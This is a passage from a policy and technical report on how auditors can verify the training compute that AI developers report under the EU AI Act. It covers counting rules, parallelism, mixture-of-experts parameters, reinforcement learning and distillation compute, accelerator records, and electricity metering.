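If a developer reports 8 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25 within the allowed error. An auditor should therefore insist on better data when the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, because the true figure could be over the threshold.

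Auditors can also use the 30% margin to check two estimates against each other. Both can be within it only if the larger is no more than about 1.86 times the smaller (1.3 divided by 0.7). If they differ by a factor of two, at least one must be outside the margin, but an average gap of 1.4 doesn't prove that either is wrong.

### Which computation counts?

Both formulas need a rule for which computation to count. Under the guidelines, developers should generally include all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The study by Erben and colleagues was also informing the Commission's work when it published the guidelines, but the guidelines differ from the study in several places.

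| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Passes that update the model's parameters | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out if the teacher no longer changes, but count its forward passes |
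| Training reward models, which score answers | Leave out | Leave out if the reward model no longer changes |
| Training models whose parameters go into the final one | Count | Usually count, but only the largest if they become parts of a mixture-of-experts model |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | Leave out | Leave out |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Leave out | No specific rule |

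The choice of rule in the row on combined models can change the compute total by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer builds one model from ten others, each trained with 2 × 10^24 operations. The total is at least 2 × 10^25 under the guidelines, which is above the threshold, but starts from 2 × 10^24 under the proposal. Erben and colleagues accept that their rule could let a developer hide computation this way, but they had seen no evidence of it happening.

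The rule on public data also has a loophole. The Commission excludes this data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A developer that used a lot of compute to generate a dataset could try to lower its total by publishing the dataset. An auditor would have to find out when the data became public and whether outsiders could get it.

### The records behind the total

No regulator has listed what a compute auditor must be able to read, so the following list is this report's own inference from the formulas and the counting rules.

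| Where errors enter | Record to read | A novice's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelism and run configuration | Launch configuration and step log | Treating every chip as a full copy of the model |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Architecture file | Using total instead of active parameters |
| Recomputed activations | Recomputation setting and the definition of utilisation | Counting the repeated work |
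| Restarts | Job history and checkpoint list | Adding up logs that overlap |
| Discarded branches | Ancestry of the released model's checkpoints | Accepting the label "experiment" |
| Reinforcement learning | Logs of generated answers and parameter updates | Counting only the answers used for updates |
| Distillation | Training code and the teacher's job logs | Overlooking the teacher's forward passes |
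| Synthetic data | Generation logs from before filtering | Counting only the samples kept |

Developers may keep these records in many systems. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record every job's GPU-hours, chip type, model and data in one database. They designed the database for a different purpose, but it would help a compute auditor find the jobs that contributed to a particular model. The auditor would still have to check the entries against code and job logs, because the developer labels its own jobs.

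### Parallelism and run configurations

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. With data parallelism, several copies of the model process different data. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's calculations among several chips. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive groups of layers to different chips.

Suppose a run uses 2,048 chips, with eight chips sharing each layer and the layers divided into 16 pipeline stages. One copy of the model then occupies 128 chips, so the cluster holds 16 copies. If each copy processes 240 passages of 4,096 tokens before the parameters change, one step covers about 15.7 million tokens. The run needs roughly 940,000 steps to reach DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens.

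A novice who thought each chip processed its own 240 passages would get a total 128 times too high, which most people would notice. A less obvious error can occur when developers start with small batches and increase them during the run, as is common. Multiplying the number of steps by the final batch size then overstates the tokens by a believable amount, so the auditor should add up the tokens processed at each step in the log.

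The configuration also helps an auditor judge whether a claimed utilisation is realistic. In a pipeline, the last stages have nothing to do at the start and end of a step, and the first stages have nothing to do in the middle, while they wait for the backward pass to reach them. In a standard schedule with *p* stages and *m* small batches per step, each chip is idle for this share of the time:

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

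With 16 stages and 48 small batches, the chips are idle 24% of the time. With 240 batches, the share falls to about 6%. If a developer claims 60% utilisation with 48 batches, its chips must have run at 79% of their peak while busy, and the auditor should ask how the developer achieved that rate.

Clusters can change during a run as well. Suppose 8,000 older chips with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s run for 10 days, and 2,000 newer chips with a peak of 989 trillion run for 60 days. The guidelines tell developers with mixed hardware to weight the peak by the number of chips of each type, which gives 447 trillion. Weighting by chip-days, the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran, gives 718 trillion. Using the lower figure for all the chip time would understate compute by 38%. The guidelines also allow a separate calculation for each period in which the number of chips stays constant,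 and an auditor should insist on it here.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. An auditor who calculated training compute from all 671 billion would get 5.96 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times the correct figure and well above the EU threshold.

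An auditor can check the figure of 37 billion active parameters against *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), which breaks the model down by layer. Of the 61 layers, 58 each contain 257 experts, with about 44 million parameters per expert, and 189 million other parameters. Each token uses nine experts per layer, so about 585 million parameters are active in each of these layers, or 33.9 billion across all 58. The other three layers and the part that produces the output add about 2.7 billion, for a total of 36.6 billion. Including the table that converts tokens into numbers raises the total to 37.6 billion, but looking up a value in that table takes almost no arithmetic, so 36.6 billion better reflects the work the chips did.

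The word "active" can also cause confusion. When a developer freezes some of a model's parameters during training, each frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six. Erben and colleagues' annex gives the formula as (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × tokens, where "active" appears to mean the parameters being trained. Using DeepSeek's 37 billion active and 671 billion total parameters in this formula would give 4.1 × 10^25 operations, about 12 times too high.

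### Recomputation, restarts and discarded branches

The hardware formula can include work that doesn't belong in the total. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them adds another forward pass, which raises the number of operations per parameter from six to eight.

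The guidelines exclude this extra work, so the auditor has to know what the developer means by utilisation. If a chip runs at 40% of its peak with full recomputation, only 30% goes to work that counts. If the reported total were calculated with 40%, the true total would be 25% lower, which is most of the 30% margin. On monitoring dashboards, "GPU utilisation" often means the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all. If a dashboard for DeepSeek's run had shown 98%, a novice who used that figure with the 16-bit peak would have calculated 9.3 × 10^24, almost three times the result of the parameter formula.

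Restarts are frequent but usually waste little compute. According to Erben and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. The run then resumes from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, and repeats the steps completed since then. In Llama 3's training, failures every three hours reduced utilisation by about 1%.

Deliberate rewinds can waste more compute. Suppose a team discovers at the end of week ten that training went wrong early in week nine, so it returns to the checkpoint from the end of week eight and trains for four more weeks. The cluster has run for 14 weeks, but the finished model reflects only 12 of them, so the hardware formula gives a result 17% higher than it would for those 12 weeks alone. The guidelines don't mention rewinds specifically. Leaving out the two lost weeks seems consistent with the exclusion of failed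 experiments, but the auditor should record the choice.

Developers also start branches of a run to try out ideas, and they abandon most of them. Erben and colleagues would exclude the abandoned branches because they contribute to general knowledge more than to one model. But if the developer later averaged a branch's parameters into the final model, its training counts, even if the branch looks abandoned. The reliable method is to trace checkpoints backwards from the released model, whatever the developer called each job.

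### Reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data

These techniques used to add little to total training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, of which only 5,000 came after pre-training and the extension to longer passages. But Erben and colleagues estimate that these later stages made up about 20% of training compute for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released soon afterwards.

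In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives scores for them and learns to produce more like those that score well. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so it uses two operations per active parameter instead of the six used to train on a token. But the model may generate far more answers than it learns from.

Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 generates 16 answers of 8,000 tokens each to a problem, and the developer trains it on four of them. Generating the 16 answers takes 9.5 × 10^15 operations, and training on the four takes 7.1 × 10^15. An auditor who applied the parameter formula only to the four answers would miss 57% of the operations.

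The gap can be much wider. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include both, since the moves depended on the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training another program. The hardware formula captures both, but generation often runs at a lower utilisation than training, so the auditor needs a separate utilisation figure for each.

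Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. The teacher's own training doesn't count, but the guidelines' general rule seems to include the teacher's forward passes during the student's training, and the listed exclusions don't cover them. These passes can take more compute than the student's own training. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters processes 10 trillion tokens for a student with 40 billion. The student's training takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations and the teacher's forward passes take 8 × 10^24, which together exceed the EU threshold.

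In the guidelines' example for synthetic data, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The training dataset contains only the 10, so an auditor who starts from the dataset would miss 90% of the generation compute. If the data came from another company's model, the developer may not know how many active parameters that model has and would have to estimate the number.

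DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly on answers from one of its R1 models, but its published cost table has no separate line for generating them. Outsiders can't tell from the table whether the 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training include that work.

An auditor should also know which parts of the calculation are too small to need close checking. Erben and colleagues examined a step in the training of Tülu 405B, an open model, that uses a second copy of the model to learn from pairs of better and worse answers. The step took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 0.001% of the total. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. The guidelines contain no such exemption, but an auditor should still spend little time on a step this small.

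### Why outsiders overestimated Claude

Outside estimates of training compute can differ from a developer's own records. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that public estimates of training compute for the company's Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

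In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on the forum, reconsidered his own guess of 3 × 10^26 for some Claude Opus models. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. His new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each. Putting both sets of numbers into the parameter formula gives:

- Old guess: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion = 3.0 × 10^26
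- New guess: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion = 7.3 × 10^25

The estimate falls by a factor of about four, although neither input changed by more than a factor of two. The number of parameters affects the estimate twice because Nesov also used it to estimate the number of tokens. He also now thinks that Anthropic trained in 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers and that the utilisation he assumed was too high. These are still guesses. An auditor with access to the architecture file and the step log wouldn't need a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, and shouldn't accept one from a developer that has the actual figures.

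Kaplan's data also weaken a check that Erben and colleagues suggest for regulators, which is to look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan uses such cases to show how much reinforcement learning can add. A surprisingly capable model may therefore have had better training methods rather than unreported compute. Its performance gives an auditor a reason to ask for the reinforcement learning logs, but it isn't evidence that the developer's figure is wrong.

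## What must an auditor know about accelerators and data-center metering?

The hardware formula uses a chip count, hours, a peak rate and a utilisation figure. Sellers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers hold evidence about the chip count and hours, and manufacturers publish the peak rate. Utilisation is harder to check because most of the evidence comes from the developer's own systems.

| Input | Main evidence | Who else may have records | Common mistake |
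|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Invoices, inventory, list of machines in each job | Seller or cloud provider | Counting spare machines |
| Hours | Scheduler logs and step logs | Cloud provider | Treating reserved time as training time |
| Peak rate | Manufacturer's datasheet | The manufacturer | Using the rate for the wrong number format |
| Utilisation | Step times, profilers and chip counters | Usually nobody | Using the share of time a chip was busy |

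### How many accelerators took part?

Invoices show how many accelerators a developer bought, and an inventory shows where they are now, but neither shows how many were used for a particular model. For example, *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model that its developers trained on 60 servers with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPUs. The team kept four more servers as spares, and whenever a server failed, they swapped in a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint.

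An inventory of that cluster would list 512 GPUs, nearly 7% more than worked on the model at any one time. Counting every server in the job logs could produce the same overcount, because the spares took over at different times. The auditor needs to know which machines each job used and when.

Auditors who check warehouse stock trace items in both directions, and a compute auditor could do the same. The auditor could pick servers from the job logs and find them in the building, which shows that the recorded machines exist. The auditor could also pick servers in the building and look for them in the logs, which can reveal machines that the logs omit. This second check matters more if the developer has a reason to underreport. A small sample can be enough. If 5% of the servers were missing from the logs, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

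### Reserved hours and training hours

On a large cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns machines to jobs and records when each job starts and ends. One training run can involve many jobs. When an error interrupted training of the Salamandra language models, someone had to submit a new job to the queue, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). An auditor who looked only for the longest job would miss part of the run.

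The scheduler's records also don't show whether a job made progress. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) addresses this by combining each job's start and end times with its first and last training steps. If one job stops at step 52,000 and the next resumes from step 50,000, the cluster has done 2,000 steps twice.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours on average. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automated systems handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

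Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Over 54 days, 16,384 GPUs provide 21.2 million GPU-hours, so up to 2.1 million of those could have gone to restarts, repeated steps and maintenance. An auditor who counted all the reserved time as training time could overstate the compute by as much as 11%.

Whether to make this deduction depends on how the developer measured utilisation. Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the run's configuration. If a developer measures 41% while training steps are running, the auditor should apply that figure only to the useful hours. If the developer averages utilisation over the whole period, the lost time has already lowered the figure, and deducting it again would understate the compute.

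The Llama 3 ratio would be a poor default for newer runs. Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 95% to 97% effective training time for a run on 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 run had about 4.2 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server.

The Llama 3 paper also contains an arithmetic error that an auditor should catch. It attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives the share as 30.1%, but the correct share is 35.3%. The paper's total for all GPU problems, 58.7%, includes the same mistake and should be 64%. The error doesn't affect the compute figure, but it shows why auditors should recalculate published numbers even when a developer has been unusually open.

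### Which peak rate applies?

A datasheet usually lists several peak rates for the same chip. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) uses 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit work on Nvidia's A100 and 156 trillion for 32-bit work. The 32-bit figure applies only when the software is allowed to use a faster, less precise method for 32-bit multiplication. The A100's rate for strict 32-bit arithmetic is 19.5 trillion. If a developer's records list only "32-bit", the auditor must check the software settings, because the two rates differ by a factor of eight.

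Sparsity causes another common error. Some Nvidia chips can skip half of the multiplications if the developer has set two of every four parameters to zero. The H100's datasheet gives 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, with a footnote that this assumes sparsity. That is twice the ordinary 16-bit rate and the same as the ordinary 8-bit rate, so an auditor who finds the figure in a spreadsheet can't tell from the number alone whether it means 16-bit with sparsity or 8-bit without it.

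Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters. This suggests using the lower rate even for a run that used sparsity, since the higher rate includes multiplications the chip skips.

Auditors also need the exact model number, because the plug-in card version of the H100 has a peak throughput about a quarter lower than the version used in most large clusters.

Two jobs that share a chip are harder to account for. If a chip trains in 16-bit numbers while generating text in 8-bit numbers, its utilisation reading doesn't separate the two. Erben and colleagues suggest using the chip's peak throughput for the smaller format, although this may overestimate the total. They expect such sharing to be rare in the largest training runs.

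### Finding a reliable utilisation figure

Enskat and Wiesner's tests show how misleading the "GPU utilisation" on a dashboard can be. They ran almost 3,000 short training runs on six GPU models. When the chips processed one passage at a time, they achieved about 1% of their peak rates or less, but Nvidia's software reported that its chips were busy 40% to 55% of the time. With 128 passages at a time, the A100 reached 28% of its peak, and the dashboard figures for Nvidia's chips approached 90%. AMD's MI210 showed 100% throughout, whether it was achieving 1% of its peak or 44%.

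A profiler, which is software that records a program's operations and how long they take, provides better evidence. The auditor could choose a few training steps, have the developer run them under a profiler, and compare the times with the step log for the whole run. The auditor should do this for each major configuration because utilisation can differ between them. Llama 3's utilisation was 43% on about 8,000 GPUs and 41% on about 16,000. The time of day matters less, since Meta found that midday heat changed training speed by only 1% to 2%.

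The chip's own counters can provide a second figure, but they record all the arithmetic the chip does, including recomputed activations. The auditor has to subtract the recomputation before comparing the two figures.

### Custom chips and rented capacity

Some developers train on chips that they or a close partner designed, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The same company may design the chip, run the data center and write the monitoring software. An auditor may then have no invoice from an outside seller and few independent tests of the chip's sensors. As the MI210 shows, readings with the same name can mean different things on different chips.

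The auditor can test a claimed peak rate by timing a calculation of known size. Multiplying two square matrices with 16,384 rows each takes about 8.8 trillion floating-point operations. If a chip does this in 10 milliseconds, it is running at 880 trillion FLOP/s, so a claimed peak of 600 trillion must be too low. The test can't establish the exact peak, because a real program rarely reaches it.

Cloud providers have their own records for the chips they rent out. Large providers usually bill training customers for the number of chips and the hours of use, according to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that providers could use billing and basic technical data to recognise large training runs and estimate their compute. To identify other details, such as the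 training data, they would need access to the customer's code and data.

An invoice gives only an upper limit on how much of the rented compute went into training. A developer that rents 10,000 chips and trains on 8,000 still pays for all of them. If it rents from several companies, each will see only part of the run. The auditor could look for missing providers in the developer's payment records.

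These records are most valuable when the provider has no stake in the result. Heim and colleagues note that some leading AI companies run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with a provider. In those cases, the records of chip use may still be accurate, but the developer's colleagues or business partners produced them.

Records can also be hard to obtain. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, where EU regulators would need help from other governments to get records. As an alternative, they suggest encouraging developers to voluntarily request the records from their providers. An audit contract could require developers to make this request, much as an emissions verifier's contract requires the operator to admit assessors.

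### Where can an auditor measure electricity use?

Between the grid connection and an accelerator, electricity usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps the equipment running during short power cuts. Power distribution units (PDUs) then divide it among the server racks. A meter at each of these points covers different equipment and losses.

| Measuring point | What the reading includes |
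|---|---|
| Grid connection | The whole site, including cooling and lighting |
| UPS output | Computing equipment and losses after the UPS |
| PDU output | Computing equipment and losses in the last cables |
| Server input | The servers, including their internal fans |
| Accelerator | The chip, its memory and nearby circuits |

The readings also come from different systems. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), which presents a tool for measuring AI power use, lists Nvidia's software for accelerators, Intel's for processors and memory, and server management systems and rack PDUs for whole servers and racks. An auditor should know which system produced a figure before comparing it with another.

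The usual way to relate a site's total electricity use to its computing is *power usage effectiveness* (PUE):

PUE = total energy used by the data center / energy used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.2 means a site uses another 0.2 kWh, mainly for cooling and electrical losses, for every kWh its computing equipment uses. The international standard ISO/IEC 30134-2 defines the measure. RiT Tech, a software company, explains the standard's three measurement categories in *ISO/IEC 30134-2:2018*, its guide to an earlier edition. Category 1 measures computing energy at the UPS output, Category 2 at the PDU output and Category 3 at the input to the computing equipment. The second edition, published in January 2026, updates the measurement requirements and still sorts measurements into categories (ISO, 2026).

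Suppose a site takes 24 GWh from the grid, of which 20.8 GWh leaves the UPS, 20.4 GWh leaves the PDUs and 20 GWh reaches the servers. The site's PUE is 1.15 if IT energy is measured at the UPS output (Category 1), 1.18 at the PDU output (Category 2) and 1.20 at the servers (Category 3). An auditor who has only the grid reading and the Category 1 figure would estimate that the servers used about 20.9 GWh, which is 4% too high.

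An international taskforce recommended measuring at the PDU output, with the UPS output as the minimum, according to JEITA's *Harmonizing Global Metrics for Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2012). The taskforce wanted the industry to eventually measure at the computing equipment itself, which would also help a compute auditor by removing one conversion.

PUE is also an annual average, whereas a training run may last two months. If the site's PUE is 1.2 over the year but 1.3 during a summer run, servers that use 20 GWh will add 26 GWh to the grid reading. An auditor who divides that by the annual figure will estimate that the servers used 21.7 GWh, about 8% too much. The auditor should use readings for the dates of the run.

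The EU's data-center energy reports also can't isolate one model's training run, because they give annual totals for a whole site. A 2024 regulation requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing power to report their energy use every year, including the site's total and the amount used by computing equipment. An auditor can check whether a developer's figures fit within these totals.

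### How accurate are the readings?

The accuracy class of an electricity meter gives its maximum error under specified conditions. A class 1 meter should be accurate to within 1% over most of its range, and a class 0.5 meter to within 0.5%. The auditor should check the class, the date of the last calibration and whether the laboratory that calibrated the meter can trace its own instruments to a national standard. Emissions verifiers already check such records for gas meters.

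A certificate for the meter doesn't cover mistakes made during installation. Large circuits carry too much current for an ordinary meter, so a current transformer reduces it by a fixed ratio. If the transformer reduces the current by a factor of 200 but the installer sets the meter for 160, every reading will be 20% too low. A recently calibrated class 0.5 meter could therefore be wrong by far more than 0.5%. Comparing the grid reading with the sum of the meters inside the building could reveal the error.

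The sensors on the accelerators are less accurate. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) examined more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and checked some of them against an external meter. Nvidia's documentation gave an error of 5 watts, but the paper found that it was usually up to about 5% of the reading, which is 35 watts for a chip drawing 700 watts. The error varied between chips without a clear pattern, so some of it should cancel out across a large cluster, although the paper warns that this isn't guaranteed.

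The sensors on the A100 and H100 also measured power for only 25 milliseconds out of every 100. When Yang and colleagues ran nine test programs once each and accepted the reported power, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average and by as much as 70%. Repeating the programs, varying their timing and discarding misleading readings at the start of each run reduced the average error to about 5%.

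Most of those programs were far shorter than a training run. Over several weeks, the sensor should sample every stage of a training step many times, unless the steps repeat in sync with its 100-millisecond cycle. The remaining error should therefore be closer to 5% than to 39%, but the study didn't test this on a large run.

Nvidia's GH200 combines a GPU with a CPU, and researchers found that one reading labelled as GPU power also included the CPU's power. An auditor who added the CPU's power to that reading would count it twice.

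Later work has changed how researchers take these measurements more than the accuracy they expect. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that Nvidia has added instantaneous readings, but that they still update only about ten times a second. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) instead uses a counter of a chip's total energy use, subtracting the reading at the start of a job from the reading at the end. This is convenient for an auditor, but the counter resets when the driver software reloads, so the auditor may have to add up many separate periods. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) still cites an error of 5% for Nvidia's power readings.

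Other manufacturers' chips need their own tests. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) compares sensors on AMD's chips with sensors elsewhere in the server.

Chip readings also leave out much of the server's power use. Eight H100s rated at 700 watts each account for 5.6 kW, but Nvidia rates the whole server at 10.2 kW. The rest covers components such as processors, memory, network equipment and fans. An auditor who compared the sum of the chip readings with a server meter would find a large gap even if both measurements were correct.

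### A cross-check on an invented cluster

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use energy consumption to estimate how many hours the hardware ran. Suppose a developer reports training a model on 10,000 accelerators for 60 days. Each one draws 1.4 kW on average, including its share of the server:

10,000 × 1.4 kW × 1,440 hours = 20.2 million kWh, or about 20 GWh

If the server meters show about 20 GWh, the reported chip count and hours are plausible. The auditor can also work backwards by dividing 20.16 million kWh by 1.4 kW, which gives the 14.4 million accelerator-hours the developer reported.

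Establishing the 1.4 kW is the difficult part. Newkirk and colleagues analysed power measurements from servers with eight H100s. None of the training workloads they studied averaged more than 7.8 kW, or 76% of the server's rated power. Estimates based on rated power were wrong by 27% to 37%. The researchers' model, which accounts for the amount of computation, was wrong by about 11% on average.

The data come from nine workloads, several of them short. The lowest average for a language model, 5.9 kW, came from a run of about two minutes, so start-up probably had a large effect. Peak readings also depend on the sampling interval. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports a maximum of about 8.4 kW from readings five minutes apart. Other servers in the later analysis reached almost 8.8 kW with readings every two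 seconds.

In the invented cluster, the uncertainty about power per accelerator matters far more than the meter's error:

| Assumption | Accelerator-hours that would explain the reading |
|---|---|
| Meter and power figure both exact | 14.4 million |
| Meter wrong by up to 1% | 14.3 to 14.5 million |
| Power per accelerator wrong by up to 11% | 13.0 to 16.2 million |
| Auditor uses rated power, and the true average is 76% of it | 10.9 million |

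With an 11% error, the check could miss 1,000 unreported accelerators. A more expensive meter wouldn't help much. The auditor would learn more by measuring the servers' power during a repeat of part of the training run, with the same settings. The settings matter because operators can limit a chip's power. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested H100s with limits from 200 to 700 watts.

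Energy reveals even less about training compute, because power doesn't rise in proportion to utilisation. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, the A100's average utilisation rose from 0.4% to 28%, a factor of 70, while its power rose only from 189 to 307 watts. If each accelerator in the invented cluster has a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 14.4 million hours could produce very different totals:

| Utilisation | Training compute |
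|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 60% | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

On the A100, each additional percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts. A 5% error in predicted power at 307 watts is about 15 watts, so a chip that appears to be at 28% utilisation could be anywhere from about 25% to 31%. Careful testing could narrow this range. When Enskat and Wiesner fitted a separate line for each chip, number format and batch size, the typical error in predicted power fell to about 1%.

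However, they tested each line on the data they had used to fit it. They also ran only one accelerator at a time, whereas chips in a large cluster also wait for data from one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists predicting a cluster's utilisation and power use from its workload as an open problem.

An auditor can still use the energy figure to spot an implausible report. Suppose the developer that trained a model on the invented cluster reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold. The accelerators would have averaged less than 9% utilisation, compared with the usual 20% to 60%. The developer might have a good explanation, such as serving customers on the same machines or running experiments that the guidelines exclude. The auditor should ask for the job logs that support it.

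An auditor can check reported GPU-hours against energy use only if the energy figure comes from a meter. Under the AI Act, a developer that doesn't know a model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. Newkirk and colleagues note that Meta estimated the carbon footprint of its Llama models from GPU-hours and the chips' rated power. Comparing such an estimate with the reported GPU-hours would be circular, because the estimate is calculated from them.

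A dishonest developer could also alter its logs or mislabel its jobs. Erben and colleagues warn that comparing a developer's own documents can't reliably detect fraud, because the documents may all repeat the same false information. Bills from an electricity supplier or an independent cloud company are harder for the developer to falsify, but the auditor should get them directly from the issuer rather than from the developer.

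### Which trades already have these skills?

People in several established trades already do parts of this work. No regulator has matched these trades to compute audits, so the table is an inference from the records described above.

| Task | Trade with relevant experience | What they may need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Check chip counts and invoices | Financial or IT asset auditor | How machines move between jobs |
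| Reconstruct training hours | Supercomputer administrator | How to gather evidence that others can review |
| Choose the peak rate and test utilisation | Performance engineer | Which operations the legal total includes |
| Check meters and PUE | Electrical metering engineer or energy auditor | How power varies during training |
| Trace readings to the reported total | Emissions verifier | How schedulers and accelerators work |

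Energy auditors and emissions verifiers would probably find the metering familiar, because they already deal with calibration records, missing readings and meters that cover more equipment than the report does. A short course could teach them where a power distribution unit sits and how the categories of power usage effectiveness (PUE) differ.

Utilization is harder to teach quickly. An auditor has to recognize when a profiler has measured an unusually slow step, or when a chip counter includes recomputation. Performance engineers do this to make training faster, but many work for AI developers, chip makers or cloud companies. Supercomputing centers are another place to look, since they run large clusters and have less of a stake in a developer's reported total.

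## What do existing AI audit rules ask of auditors?

Existing AI audit rules call for expertise and independence, but few distinguish the roles in an audit team, require tests of whether people can do the work, or limit auditors to subjects they understand. The rules closest to the emissions model cover company procedures or AI products such as facial recognition, while the rules for large general-purpose models are looser. None of the rules or proposals discussed below appears to list skill in measuring training compute as a qualification for auditors.

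### Certifying a company's procedures

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, is for firms that certify AI management systems. These systems are the policies, procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control how it develops or uses AI. The standard adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems.

Together, the two standards have all three features of the emissions rules. Each audit team has a leader, and technical experts advise the auditors. Whoever decides whether to grant the certificate must not have taken part in the audit. The firm must write competence criteria for each function and each "technical area", and it must periodically watch its auditors at work on a client's site. The technical areas resemble activity groups, although the firm has more say in how to define them.

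But the certificate covers the company's procedures, not any particular figure. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, includes a control on documenting computing resources. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer keeps an inventory of its accelerators and has a method for counting FLOP. The developer could still pass even if an engineer doubled the total by using the H100's peak rate with sparsity.

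### Notified bodies and the EU code of practice

A notified body is a firm that an EU country has approved to check certain products before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, these bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. Developers assess most other high-risk systems themselves.

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the developers it assesses and to have permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI system. The requirement that staff also know about "data and data computing" seems relevant to compute audits, but it doesn't mention counting operations. The Act doesn't require a separate lead auditor or reviewer, or say how staff must prove their ability. A body can submit an accreditation certificate or other evidence to show that it is competent.

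The Act is stricter about scope. A body must state in its application which types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess, and the national authority must list those types when it notifies the Commission. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a standard list of codes for these types, much like the numbered activity groups for emissions verifiers. But notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models, which are the models subject to the 10^25 threshold.

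For those models, the EU has a voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025. Developers that sign the safety part agree, with some exceptions, to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk. The evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk they test for, experience in evaluating models and suitable information security. For evaluation teams in general, the code lists a PhD or three years of relevant applied work as examples of suitable backgrounds. Under the European accreditation documents, this kind of evidence is not enough by itself.

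The expertise must match the risk, so expertise in biological weapons wouldn't qualify someone to test for cyberattacks. This requirement works like a sector scope, except that the developer decides whether the evaluator meets it. A developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one. The code's documentation form includes training compute and the method used to calculate it, but the external evaluators don't have to check either.

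### Two kinds of auditor in the FRONTIER Act

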